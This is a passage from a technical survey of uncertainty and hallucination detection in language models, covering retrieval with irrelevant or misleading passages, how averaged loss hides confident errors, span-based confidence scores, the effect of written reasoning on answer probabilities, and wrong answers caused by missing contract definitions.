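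The fall came from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer. When Llama 2 gave the same answer with and without the document, entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909. The document evidently led the model to give new answers with more confidence, though it contained no evidence for them. Soudani and colleagues found a similar problem when retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A good uncertainty score should rise in that case, but semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55 with a standard keyword retriever.

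In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They added ten irrelevant documents to the ten the system had retrieved. Most RAG methods became less accurate and less certain on LCA, a set of questions about a code repository, and on DialFact, a dataset for checking claims made in conversations. The extra documents made little difference on ODEX, a programming dataset. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, already answered 88% of the ODEX questions correctly without retrieval, compared with 21% for LCA and 47% for DialFact.

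The two results are consistent because they come from different comparisons. Soudani and colleagues compared an irrelevant document with no document, while the URAG experiment compared a mixture of useful and irrelevant documents with the useful ones alone. In both, the model was most certain when it had only relevant text. A fall in uncertainty after retrieval therefore doesn't show that the system found the right evidence.

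URAG also measures uncertainty differently. It turns each task into a multiple-choice question and uses conformal prediction, which keeps every answer option that passes a threshold. Researchers fit the threshold on questions with known answers so that the set of kept options contains the correct one with a chosen frequency. A larger set means more uncertainty. If the model assigns low probability to correct answers, the threshold has to be more lenient, and the sets grow. Because set size depends on an answer key and own-answer loss doesn't, URAG's results don't show that perplexity would have risen too.

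Misleading passages are harder to detect than irrelevant ones because they supply an answer. Hsu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times, with a different passage each time, and kept the answer with the lowest entropy. This raised the average F1 score to 0.515, from 0.477 with the top-ranked passage. But the average entropy of the first answer token was lower with misleading passages (1.22) than with the others (1.33). The selected answer came from a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more than the 28.9% expected from a random choice.

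Their remedy is a fixed sentence inserted between the passage and the question. They used reinforcement learning to find one that would raise the model's entropy on misleading passages and leave it low on supporting ones. Adding the sentence cut the share of misleading selections to 26.0% and raised F1 to 0.534, but the improvement is small and training required labelled passages. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports the same weakness on questions that models could answer correctly on their own. When given a misleading context, the models answered incorrectly while their uncertainty stayed low.

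### Support and truth

A misleading passage can support a false answer. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer faithful if the retrieved text entails it and factual if it is true. In the shortened travel guide example, the answer "the right" is factual but not faithful. If a retriever had found an outdated version of the contract with a 14-day notice period, the answer "14" would be faithful but not factual.

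Whether an answer must be supported by the supplied evidence or only be correct depends on its purpose. A lawyer who asks what a contract says needs an answer based on its text, not a guess that happens to be right. Someone who wants to know a capital city may not care whether the passage mentions it. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that hallucination should mean factual error, so a true statement from the model's internal knowledge wouldn't count, even if it hides a gap in the evidence.

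Even a metric meant to measure whether evidence supports an answer can fail to detect that evidence is missing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that counts claims as faithful unless they contradict the context. Answers written with retrieved passages scored about 0.90, while answers written with no context scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict.

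Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, judge the passages instead of the answer's probability. To create training data, they have the model answer each question from one passage at a time and give that passage a utility score:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and e, between 0 and 1, measures how far the passage supports the answer. A small separate model learns to predict this utility score from the question and the passage. For a new question, the system takes the highest predicted score among the retrieved passages. A low value means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

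Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested three models on six datasets with five passages per question. Perplexity detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.83, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 for passage utility. The gap was widest on RefuNQ, which asks about things that don't exist, so no passage could supply an answer. Perplexity scored 0.51 to 0.62 there, and passage utility scored 0.80 to 0.82. Passage utility has an advantage in this comparison because they trained a separate predictor for each model and dataset, while perplexity needs no training. Even so, perplexity was slightly better on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B (0.80 against 0.78).

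The utility score also merges support with truth. A correct answer with no support and a wrong answer with full support both get 0.5. Fadeeva and colleagues keep the two apart in their method, FRANQ, which estimates the probability that a claim is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

A separate model estimates how well the passages support the claim. For long answers, FRANQ then estimates whether the claim is true from the probability that the answering model assigns to its words. For faithful claims, it uses the probability with the passages in the prompt. For unfaithful claims, it uses the probability without them, since such a claim must come from the model's internal knowledge. The best version also adjusts each estimate with labelled examples.

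On long answers to 76 questions, this version scored between 0.18 and 0.35 for four models, on a scale where 0 means discarding claims at random and 1 is ideal. Perplexity scored between −0.08 and 0.17. This version was clearly better for every model, but both methods were far from ideal.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested short answers from Llama 3B with flawed evidence. When they replaced half the passages with unrelated ones, the support estimate alone still scored 0.23. When they had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half the passages, it fell to −0.03, since support from a false passage doesn't show that an answer is true. The score for the answer's probability without the passages rose from 0.22 in the first test to 0.41 in the second. FRANQ did best in both tests, but for the second the researchers replaced its estimate for faithful answers with the probability without the passages.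 An engineer would have to suspect errors in the documents to make the same change.

In the example of the missing contract clause, suppose the support estimate for "30" is 0.1, the model gives "30" a probability of 0.95 without any passages, and its estimated probability of being true if the passages support it is also 0.95. Before any adjustment, FRANQ puts the probability that "30" is true at 0.95, although the correct answer is 10. The low support estimate shows that the evidence is missing, but the estimate of truth still depends on the model's confidence in its default answer.

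## How can a wrong answer have a low average loss?

In the contract example, the model with a strong default has a low loss because it gives its wrong answer a high probability. Even the model without a strong default can have a low average loss if it writes a whole sentence, because the average includes the predictable words around the number.

### Dilution by averaging

Suppose the hesitant model states the notice period in a sentence of 20 tokens. It guesses the number with a probability of 0.20, while the other 19 tokens are routine legal phrasing with a probability of 0.99 each. The number alone has a loss of 1.61, but the average over the sentence is

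$$\frac{1.61 + 19 \times 0.01}{20} = 0.09$$

A model that knew the number and also gave it a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 0.01. A search trigger with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both sentences. If the same guess were the only one in a 200-token answer, the average would fall to 0.02. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, call this the dilution effect.

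The total loss would show the guess, because the total is 1.80 with the guess and 0.20 without it. This only works when comparing answers of similar length, since every token adds to the total.

Averaging also hides errors in the reference-answer loss. Suppose two models score the same correct text of 1,000 tokens. Model A gives 999 of the tokens a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.0001, for an average loss of 0.0102. Model B gives every token 0.99, for an average loss of 0.0101. Given the correct text up to each point, model B would choose the right token every time under greedy decoding. Model A would get one wrong, and that token could be the notice period. A confident error therefore clearly raises the reference-answer loss only when the wrong token makes up a large enough share of the answer.

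### A wrong copy with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved that in some cases this dilution can bring the average loss of a wrong answer arbitrarily close to zero. They used a copying task, in which a model receives a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and must output the same bits. For example, if the input is 01010 and the stop symbol, the correct output is 01010.

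The proof assumes that the model is a decoder-only Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that the numbers encoding each token's position meet a mathematical condition called compactness, as they do in most common schemes. It also assumes that the model decodes greedily, always choosing the most probable token, and that its software keeps every probability above a tiny minimum, which limits the loss on any single token. Finally, it assumes that there is an infinite string of bits whose beginning the model can copy correctly at any length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1−γ, where γ is below 0.5.

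The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take the first N bits of the string that the model copies well. In the simplest case, these are N zeros.
2. Change one bit, for example the last zero to a one. The two prompts now differ in only about 1/N of their symbols.
3. Apply a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025. If two prompts of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places, the model's output probabilities for them are almost identical. A large enough N meets this condition.
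4. The model clearly favoured zero at every position for the original prompt, so it still does for the changed one. It writes N zeros, and the copy is wrong in one place.
5. Average the loss over the correct bits. At N−1 positions the correct bit is still a zero and its loss is nearly as low as before. At the changed position the loss is high, but it stays below the ceiling, and dividing by N makes its contribution as small as we like.

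If the ceiling is 20, the wrong bit adds at most 0.02 to the average loss at N = 1,000 and 0.002 at N = 10,000. The correctly copied bits add at most −ln(1−γ), which is about 0.001 for γ = 0.001. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the average loss on the wrongly copied string tends to zero as N grows.

Veličković and colleagues measure this loss on the correct bits, so it is a reference-answer loss, although each bit follows the model's own earlier output rather than the earlier correct bits. The own-answer loss is also low because, by the same continuity argument, the model gives each zero it writes, including the wrong one, a probability close to 1−γ. Looking at individual tokens would reveal the one very high value that averaging hides in the reference-answer loss, but it would not help with the own-answer loss, which has no high values.

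The error can also occur with sampling instead of greedy decoding. With sampling, the chance of at least one mistake in copying the original string is at most Nγ, which is 1% for 100 bits and γ = 0.0001. When this chance is small and the string is long enough for the continuity theorem to apply, the model will probably also write the original string in response to the changed prompt. Training doesn't easily correct the error, because the training loss is also an average and the correction from a single wrong bit shrinks as the string grows.

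Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on strings of N zeros and strings of N−1 zeros followed by a one. They tested a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model that they prompted to copy. In both models, the output probabilities for the two prompts became more alike as N grew. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high for most lengths, while the probability of copying the string with the one collapsed. The average losses converged.

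The Gemma results are noisy. Gemma has a large vocabulary and counts badly, so it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, which added noise to both the probabilities and the losses. Veličković and colleagues drew trend lines through the results, so this test supports the general direction but not precise values.

The theorem proves that such strings exist for any model that meets the assumptions. It doesn't establish how often real prompts resemble them, and the length at which the effect begins depends on the model.

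### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

Even without dilution, the average reference-answer loss can be lower for the less accurate model. In the first section's example, the more accurate model had the higher loss because it was overconfident, but this can also happen when it is underconfident. By the formula that Veličković and colleagues use for questions with two possible answers, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.500. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.551, so anyone who selects by loss would pick the less accurate model.

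We can also calculate how accurate a more confident model has to be to match an old one. If L is the old model's loss and 1−γ′ the new model's confidence, the required accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{L + \ln\gamma'}{\ln\gamma' - \ln(1-\gamma')}$$

If the model with 0.8 for both raises its confidence to 0.95, its accuracy must rise to 0.847 to keep the loss from increasing. At a confidence of 0.99, its accuracy must reach 0.893. A new model that is right 87% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 is therefore more accurate but has a higher loss. A model can also become less accurate while its loss improves. If the model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.6 raises its confidence to 0.8, its accuracy can fall to 0.763 before its loss gets worse.

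A real model's confidence varies, so Veličković and colleagues also trained a Transformer to decide whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with a lower loss were almost always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. It was also one of the most confident copies, so each mistake added a lot to its loss.

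That is one small task, chosen because Transformers generalize poorly to longer strings on it. The result also concerns choosing between models by their average loss over a test set. An engineer looking for missing information compares answers from a single model, and the formula doesn't predict how well the loss would rank those answers.

### Keeping only the tokens that need the context

Researchers studying long documents encountered dilution early. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* reports that perplexity stays low, or even falls, as the input grows, and suggests that it may reflect only how well a model predicts from nearby text. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to averaging over all tokens. In one of their tests, a model must find the number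 on a named line of a long prompt and state it in a sentence. Most of that sentence repeats the wording of the question. The perplexity of the number's tokens correlated strongly with accuracy, but the perplexity of the other tokens was almost uncorrelated with it.

Ordinary text has no marked answer tokens, so Fang and colleagues find them by shortening the context. For each token x_i, they compute

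$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_i) = \ln p(x_i \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

This long-short difference (LSD) is large when the model needs distant text to predict the token. LongPPL is the perplexity over tokens whose LSD is above 2 and whose log-probability under the full context is above −2. This means the full context must make the token more than 7.4 times as likely as the short context does, and must give it a probability above 0.135. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict with the full context.

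In the contract example, suppose the notice clause is at the start of a long document and the short context leaves it out. For the model with a strong default, the probability of "10" rises from 0.01 to 0.97 with the full context, so the LSD is 4.57 and the token counts. For the hesitant model, it rises from 0.15 to 0.97, so the LSD is 1.87, just too low for the token to count.

On the task with the recorded number, the LSD alone separated answer tokens from others with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the minimum probability raised this to 98.2%. In a set of long government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had an LSD above 2. Fang and colleagues computed both measures on 50 of these reports for a range of models, with K set to 4,096, and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with the benchmark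 scores, since models with lower perplexity should score higher.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by the effect of the long context | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

A separate model, Qwen2 72B, selected the tokens for these results. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well in that role. But when each model selected its own tokens, LongPPL scores no longer separated strong models from weak ones.

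The measure needs enough tokens to average over. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten selected tokens because their values were unstable and occasionally extremely large. The measure also offers no advantage on short texts. In a comparison of reasoning strategies for Gemma 3 4B, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

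LongPPL compares models on existing text. It needs a reference answer and the full context, so it can't warn a running system that a clause never reached the model. Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL would largely avoid the dilution in their proof, since it averages over far fewer tokens. But they don't think averaging is the whole problem, because their formula for accuracy and confidence goes wrong even when each answer is a single token.

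In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the tokens by hand has its own difficulty. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few pivotal words, such as "Katherine can't help herself", which is grammatical, and "Katherine can't help himself", which isn't. They put each pair into two prompts, one that labels the sentences correctly and one that swaps them, and measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the pivotal words.

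They tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For sentences with an ambiguous meaning, the pivotal words accounted for most of the difference and sometimes all of it. For agreement errors like the one with Katherine, and for sentences that put an object where a person belongs, the pivotal words accounted for at most half. The full stop at the end of the sentence contributed a little in several models. A model could also score well on a task while most of the difference came from other words. Changing one fact can therefore affect the loss on tokens that don't state it, and measuring only the tokens that do misses part of the effect.

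### Scoring the least certain part of an answer

A running system has no reference text and doesn't know in advance which token matters. It can still look for the weakest point in its own answer. The simplest such score is the lowest token probability, but Qiao and colleagues point out that a rare name can have a low probability and still be correct. They argue that false statements usually extend over several tokens, such as a whole name or date, and average the probabilities p_i in a sliding window of w tokens:

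$$\mathrm{LSC} = \min_j \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} p_{j+k}$$

Lowest span confidence (LSC) is the average over the least certain window of tokens, usually with w = 3. In the 20-token sentence, the window around the guessed number averages (0.20 + 0.99 + 0.99)/3 = 0.73, while a sentence without a guess scores 0.99. Adding 180 easy tokens doesn't change either value. Three neighbouring tokens at 0.5 score 0.50, so a run of doubtful tokens gets a lower score than an isolated guess.

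Qiao and colleagues tested four models from the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families on four sets of questions. They compared LSC with perplexity and with EigenScore, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models. Labels were based on how similar each answer was in meaning to the reference answer.

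| Dataset | Perplexity | LSC | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.724 | 0.781 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.742 |
| SQuAD | 0.411 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| CoQA | 0.537 | 0.695 | 0.707 |

LSC beat perplexity for every model on every dataset and roughly matched EigenScore, which needs five extra answers per question. Its gain over perplexity was very small on TriviaQA and large on SQuAD, where perplexity tended to rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones for all four models. Windows of two or three tokens generally worked best, and the advantage shrank beyond four tokens because more easy tokens were again averaged with the doubtful ones.

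Part of the gain may come from answer length. A minimum cannot rise as an answer gets longer, so LSC tends to flag long answers as suspicious, and strict labels also penalise long answers. When Qiao and colleagues switched to word-overlap labels and lowered the cut-off to 0.3, perplexity scored slightly higher than LSC for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions (0.685 to 0.674). For Qwen2.5 7B, LSC still scored higher (0.762 to 0.712).

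*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) notes that averaging confidence over a long chain of reasoning can hide uncertain segments, and it filters out chains whose confidence is low within a window. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined this method and concluded that, on the chains it studied, much of what the filter detects is an effect of chain length.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average with the extreme. They compute the entropy at every position of an answer and take the mean, h̄, and the maximum, h_max. They then look up both values in a reference distribution F₀ of token entropies, ideally built from answers known to be correct:

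$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \, F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean exceeds 60% of the reference values and the maximum exceeds 98%, the calibrated entropy score (CES) is 0.77. A single very uncertain position can therefore raise the score even when the mean looks normal.

They tested ten models on eight datasets, with 500 answers for each combination. The gain over perplexity was small in the two models they report in detail. The average AUROC over the eight datasets was 0.665 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.660 for perplexity, and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.674. Those differences are much smaller than the uncertainty of the individual results, which is about 0.03. They also used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score, which may make the score look slightly better than it is.

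Villani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of detecting a hallucination approaches 1 as the answer gets longer. The proof treats the entropies in an answer as independent draws from one distribution, so every extra token of a false answer adds evidence. This assumption doesn't hold for the 20-token sentence, where only the number is uncertain and the other tokens look the same as in a correct answer. They also acknowledge that the score has no power when a model hallucinates with high probability, because such an answer has the same entropies as a correct one. Taking a minimum or maximum can find a doubtful token that the average hides, but it can't detect a confident error, because none of the tokens are doubtful.

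### An answer that follows written reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this can make a doubtful answer look certain. Suppose the hesitant model, without the notice clause, first writes several paragraphs about typical contracts and concludes that the period must be 30 days. Its final answer, "30", might then have a probability of 0.99, because the preceding text already states the number, and a loss of 0.01 instead of 1.61. The model made its guess earlier, when it first wrote "30" in its reasoning. Averaging over the reasoning would include that guess, but hundreds of other tokens would reduce its effect on the average.

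*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning and used the probabilities of the answer options to detect errors. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning.

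| Model and dataset | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, after reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.798 | 0.747 |
| Llama, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| DeepSeek, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% | 72.4% | 0.731 | 0.683 |
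| DeepSeek, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

Reasoning made both models more accurate on all three datasets, but their probabilities became less useful for identifying the remaining errors. The entropy over the answer options fell by 49% to 93%. After reasoning, the DeepSeek model assigned about as much probability to its wrong answers as to its answers overall.

The table doesn't prove that reasoning inflates confidence in any given wrong answer. Reasoning corrects many of the easier errors, and the remaining ones may have been harder to detect anyway. The absolute figures also warrant some caution. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured only 69.1% accuracy for the same Llama model on MMLU, so the two studies must have scored it differently.

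Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Cost of Reasoning*, from models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 questions for which Qwen3-VL 8B's final answer also appeared in its reasoning. They replaced every mention of that answer in the reasoning with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. Since the answers stayed the same, any change in probability had to come from the text before them.

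Perplexity scored 0.469 at ranking the answers (0 is random, 1 is ideal) when the model answered directly, but 0.075 when it reasoned first. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.436, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.146. The model was less confident after longer reasoning, so length doesn't explain the inflated confidence. A better explanation is that the model's probabilities measure how well the final answer agrees with its own reasoning.

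The effect was stronger in a version of the model trained to reason. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, this version was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the standard version answering directly. Perplexity's score fell from 0.406 to −0.050, slightly worse than random. The masking test gave a less clear result on this dataset because masking random tokens also made the ranking much worse. Removing parts of a calculation may damage the reasoning.

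The confidence a model states in words behaves differently. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models, and attributes this to the way they adjust it as they reason. But *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that more reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy, at least in small models on questions designed to mislead them.

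Welch and colleagues got better results by having the model reason and answer ten times and counting how many answers agreed. On MathVista, this method's score rose from 0.345 without reasoning to 0.684 with prompted reasoning. Each attempt can reach a different conclusion, so the count reflects some of the uncertainty that the probability of a single final answer no longer reflects.

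## Which errors do models make with high confidence?

Averaging and written reasoning can hide uncertainty that the model's probabilities showed at some point. For other wrong answers, the probabilities never show uncertainty, as when the model with a strong default answers "30" even though the notice clause is missing. Documents that give ordinary words a special meaning are useful for studying such errors, because the model can always default to the ordinary meaning.

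### Familiar words with a local meaning

A distribution agreement in CUAD, a collection of 510 commercial contracts, limits the word "Trademarks" to a list of names in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer when someone uses the Trademarks without permission. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked a language model whether this duty covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. The model answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. The reporting clause doesn't show that the word has a narrow meaning, because its writer expected readers to know the definitions. Systems that show a model only a few passages often leave the definition out. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on CUAD, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included it.

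Reader models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a local definition. Each question had four options and was about a consequence of that definition. The questions were built from CUAD, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and a synthetic vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The synthetic vocabulary consists of common words with a new meaning, invented words, and words in their usual meaning. The main reader models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash.

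The OpenAI models can use a definition when the prompt gives one. On 1,244 questions that state a new meaning for a word, GPT-5.6-terra followed that meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-6-astra 99.8%, compared with 63.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The error rates on the synthetic questions without definitions were as follows:

| Kind of term | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
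| Common words with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented words | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Words in their usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worst on common words with a new meaning, not invented words, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. An invented word has no usual meaning, so the model has to work out its meaning from the surrounding text. The three groups contain different questions, however, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

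Asking a second model gives limited protection. DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong incorrect, whereas Wu and Xiao would expect 29% if the two models erred independently. The overlap could arise because both models assume the same default meanings, or because some questions are difficult for other reasons or have a faulty answer key.

### Wrong answers that repeat

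Wu and Xiao call an error stable if the model gives the same wrong answer every time they ask. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 synthetic questions once with greedy decoding and ten more times with sampling. The greedy answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these (41%), all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, and a majority vote among the samples was wrong on 142 (62%). On questions about common words with a new meaning, the figures were 44% and 65%.

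Wu and Xiao didn't report token losses for any of the readers. But they sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so repeated errors give a rough idea of the loss. If a wrong option has a probability of 0.5, the model will choose it in all ten samples about 0.1% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, this happens 35% of the time. The chance reaches 5% only if the probability is at least 0.74, which means a loss of at most 0.30. Many of the 93 stable errors therefore probably had a low loss.

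This inference is less secure because, on 61 other questions, the greedy answer was wrong but all ten samples were correct. For a one-letter answer, no option other than the greedy choice can have a probability above 0.5, so all ten samples should choose the same other option at most once in a thousand attempts. 61 such cases in 229 are far too many to be chance. The greedy and sampled runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their settings or in how the provider ran the model.

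### Confidence with and without the answer key

Wu and Xiao then tested whether any of four signals could rank DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong answers above its correct ones. Two came from DeepSeek itself: disagreement among its ten samples, and the confidence it stated in words. The other two came from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that read the same questions without the definitions and gave each of the four options a probability. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of term.

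| Signal | New meaning | Invented | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among DeepSeek's samples | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| DeepSeek's stated confidence | 0.463 | 0.715 | 0.644 |
| Small model's uncertainty, without the answer key | 0.537 | 0.718 | 0.810 |
| Small model's score, with the answer key | 0.803 | 0.779 | 0.921 |

For common words with a new meaning, the 95% intervals of the first three signals all include 0.5, so none is clearly better than chance. The small model's uncertainty is the closest measure to a token loss. It is 1 minus the probability of the small model's most probable option, so it ranks questions in the same order as the own-answer loss of a one-token answer. Its AUROC for predicting GPT-6-astra's errors on these words was 0.523. These results suggest that the readers' own losses would also give little warning, but they don't test this directly, because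 they use one model's uncertainty to predict another model's errors.

With the answer key, the small model's score becomes

$$R = 1 - p(\text{correct option})$$

Suppose the small model gives "yes, report it" a probability of 0.95 in the Trademarks question and the correct option 0.02. On another question, it gives the correct option 0.95. Its uncertainty is 0.05 both times, but R is 0.98 for the first question and 0.05 for the second. R ranks questions in the same order as the reference-answer loss, which here is 3.91 and 0.05. Wu and Xiao calculate both measures from the same model probabilities, but uncertainty uses the probability of the model's top option, while R uses the probability of the option the answer key marks as correct.

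The key makes the largest difference for common words with a new meaning, where it raises the AUROC from 0.537 to 0.803. We would expect this if the small model and DeepSeek share a misleading default. The small model would then give the correct option little probability without being uncertain. Over all 456 questions, the AUROC of R was 0.848.

R also works well for words in their usual meaning, so Wu and Xiao describe it as a measure of general difficulty, not a detector of missing definitions. It can help evaluators choose which questions to check first. Wu and Xiao sorted 6,529 contract questions into five groups by R and had GPT-5.6-terra answer 300 from each. The error rate rose from 1.0% in the lowest group to 52.3% in the highest. R can't be used to flag errors in a running system because calculating it requires the answer key.

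A confidence signal can improve once the definition is in the prompt. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score for its own answers. Without definitions, this score had an AUROC of 0.643 on the synthetic questions and 0.636 on a set of contract questions. With a short explanation based on the source, the AUROCs rose to 0.815 and 0.868. Similarly, perplexity detected unsupported details well in Ansari and Agrahari's altered answers when the evidence was provided. But the explanations also cut Jev's error rate on the synthetic questions from 41.8% to 4.6%, so the second test involved far fewer errors, and different ones.

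### Where the missing meaning has to come from

If a model has learned a term's special meaning but doesn't apply it, asking the model to explain the term first might help. Wu and Xiao tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 761 synthetic questions. They told the model the domain, such as a trading desk, and asked it to explain the term without seeing the source. They then added the explanation to the prompt and compared its effect with that of two texts based on the source.

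| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Source definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Explanation that a model wrote from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

DeepSeek's own explanation changed many answers but made almost as many worse as better. Neither the prompt nor the model's internal knowledge included the special meaning, so it had to come from the source.

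Word matching may account for part of the accuracy gain from the source definition. On 456 of the questions, choosing the option that shared the most words with the model-written explanation would have given the keyed answer 69% of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where word overlap did not single out an option for any of the three texts. On those questions, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the source definition and fell to 54.4% with DeepSeek's own explanation.

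The definitions helped less in real contracts. On 1,500 CUAD questions, they raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, fixing 163 of its 320 errors but making 83 correct answers wrong. Supplying a definition can still leave information missing, because the definition may refer to another part of the document. One question depended on a redacted exhibit.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions or answer keys, most of which were drafted by language models. When two models checked 20 questions from each collection against the source, both supported the key on 18 synthetic questions, 13 from contracts, 5 from the exchange's documentation and 3 from Reddit. One of the researchers also reviewed 27 questions, including 17 chosen because the models had disagreed. The source supported the key for 10 of the 27, while 14 were invalid or lacked enough support and 3 were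 borderline.

Removing those 14 questions hardly changed the rankings and didn't change the count of 93 stable errors. This is only mildly reassuring because most of the other answer keys remain unreviewed. The synthetic results deserve the most weight because Wu and Xiao fixed the terms' meanings before generating any text. The experiment doesn't show how often missing definitions cause problems in practice. Adding definitions to two existing contract benchmarks changed their scores by at most 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points.

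### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also give a confident wrong answer when it isn't missing any information. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied questions that a model can consistently answer correctly, until a seemingly trivial change to the prompt leads it to give a wrong answer with high certainty. They looked for such cases in three steps:

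1. They had the model answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They kept the question only if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly.
2. They put a short text before the question and had the model answer again. One text sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. The other is about two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a hard test. It includes deliberate spelling mistakes.
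3. For each wrong answer, they measured the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and the semantic entropy. They counted an answer as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones.

Base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Between 10% and 40% of their wrong answers passed the threshold for high confidence.

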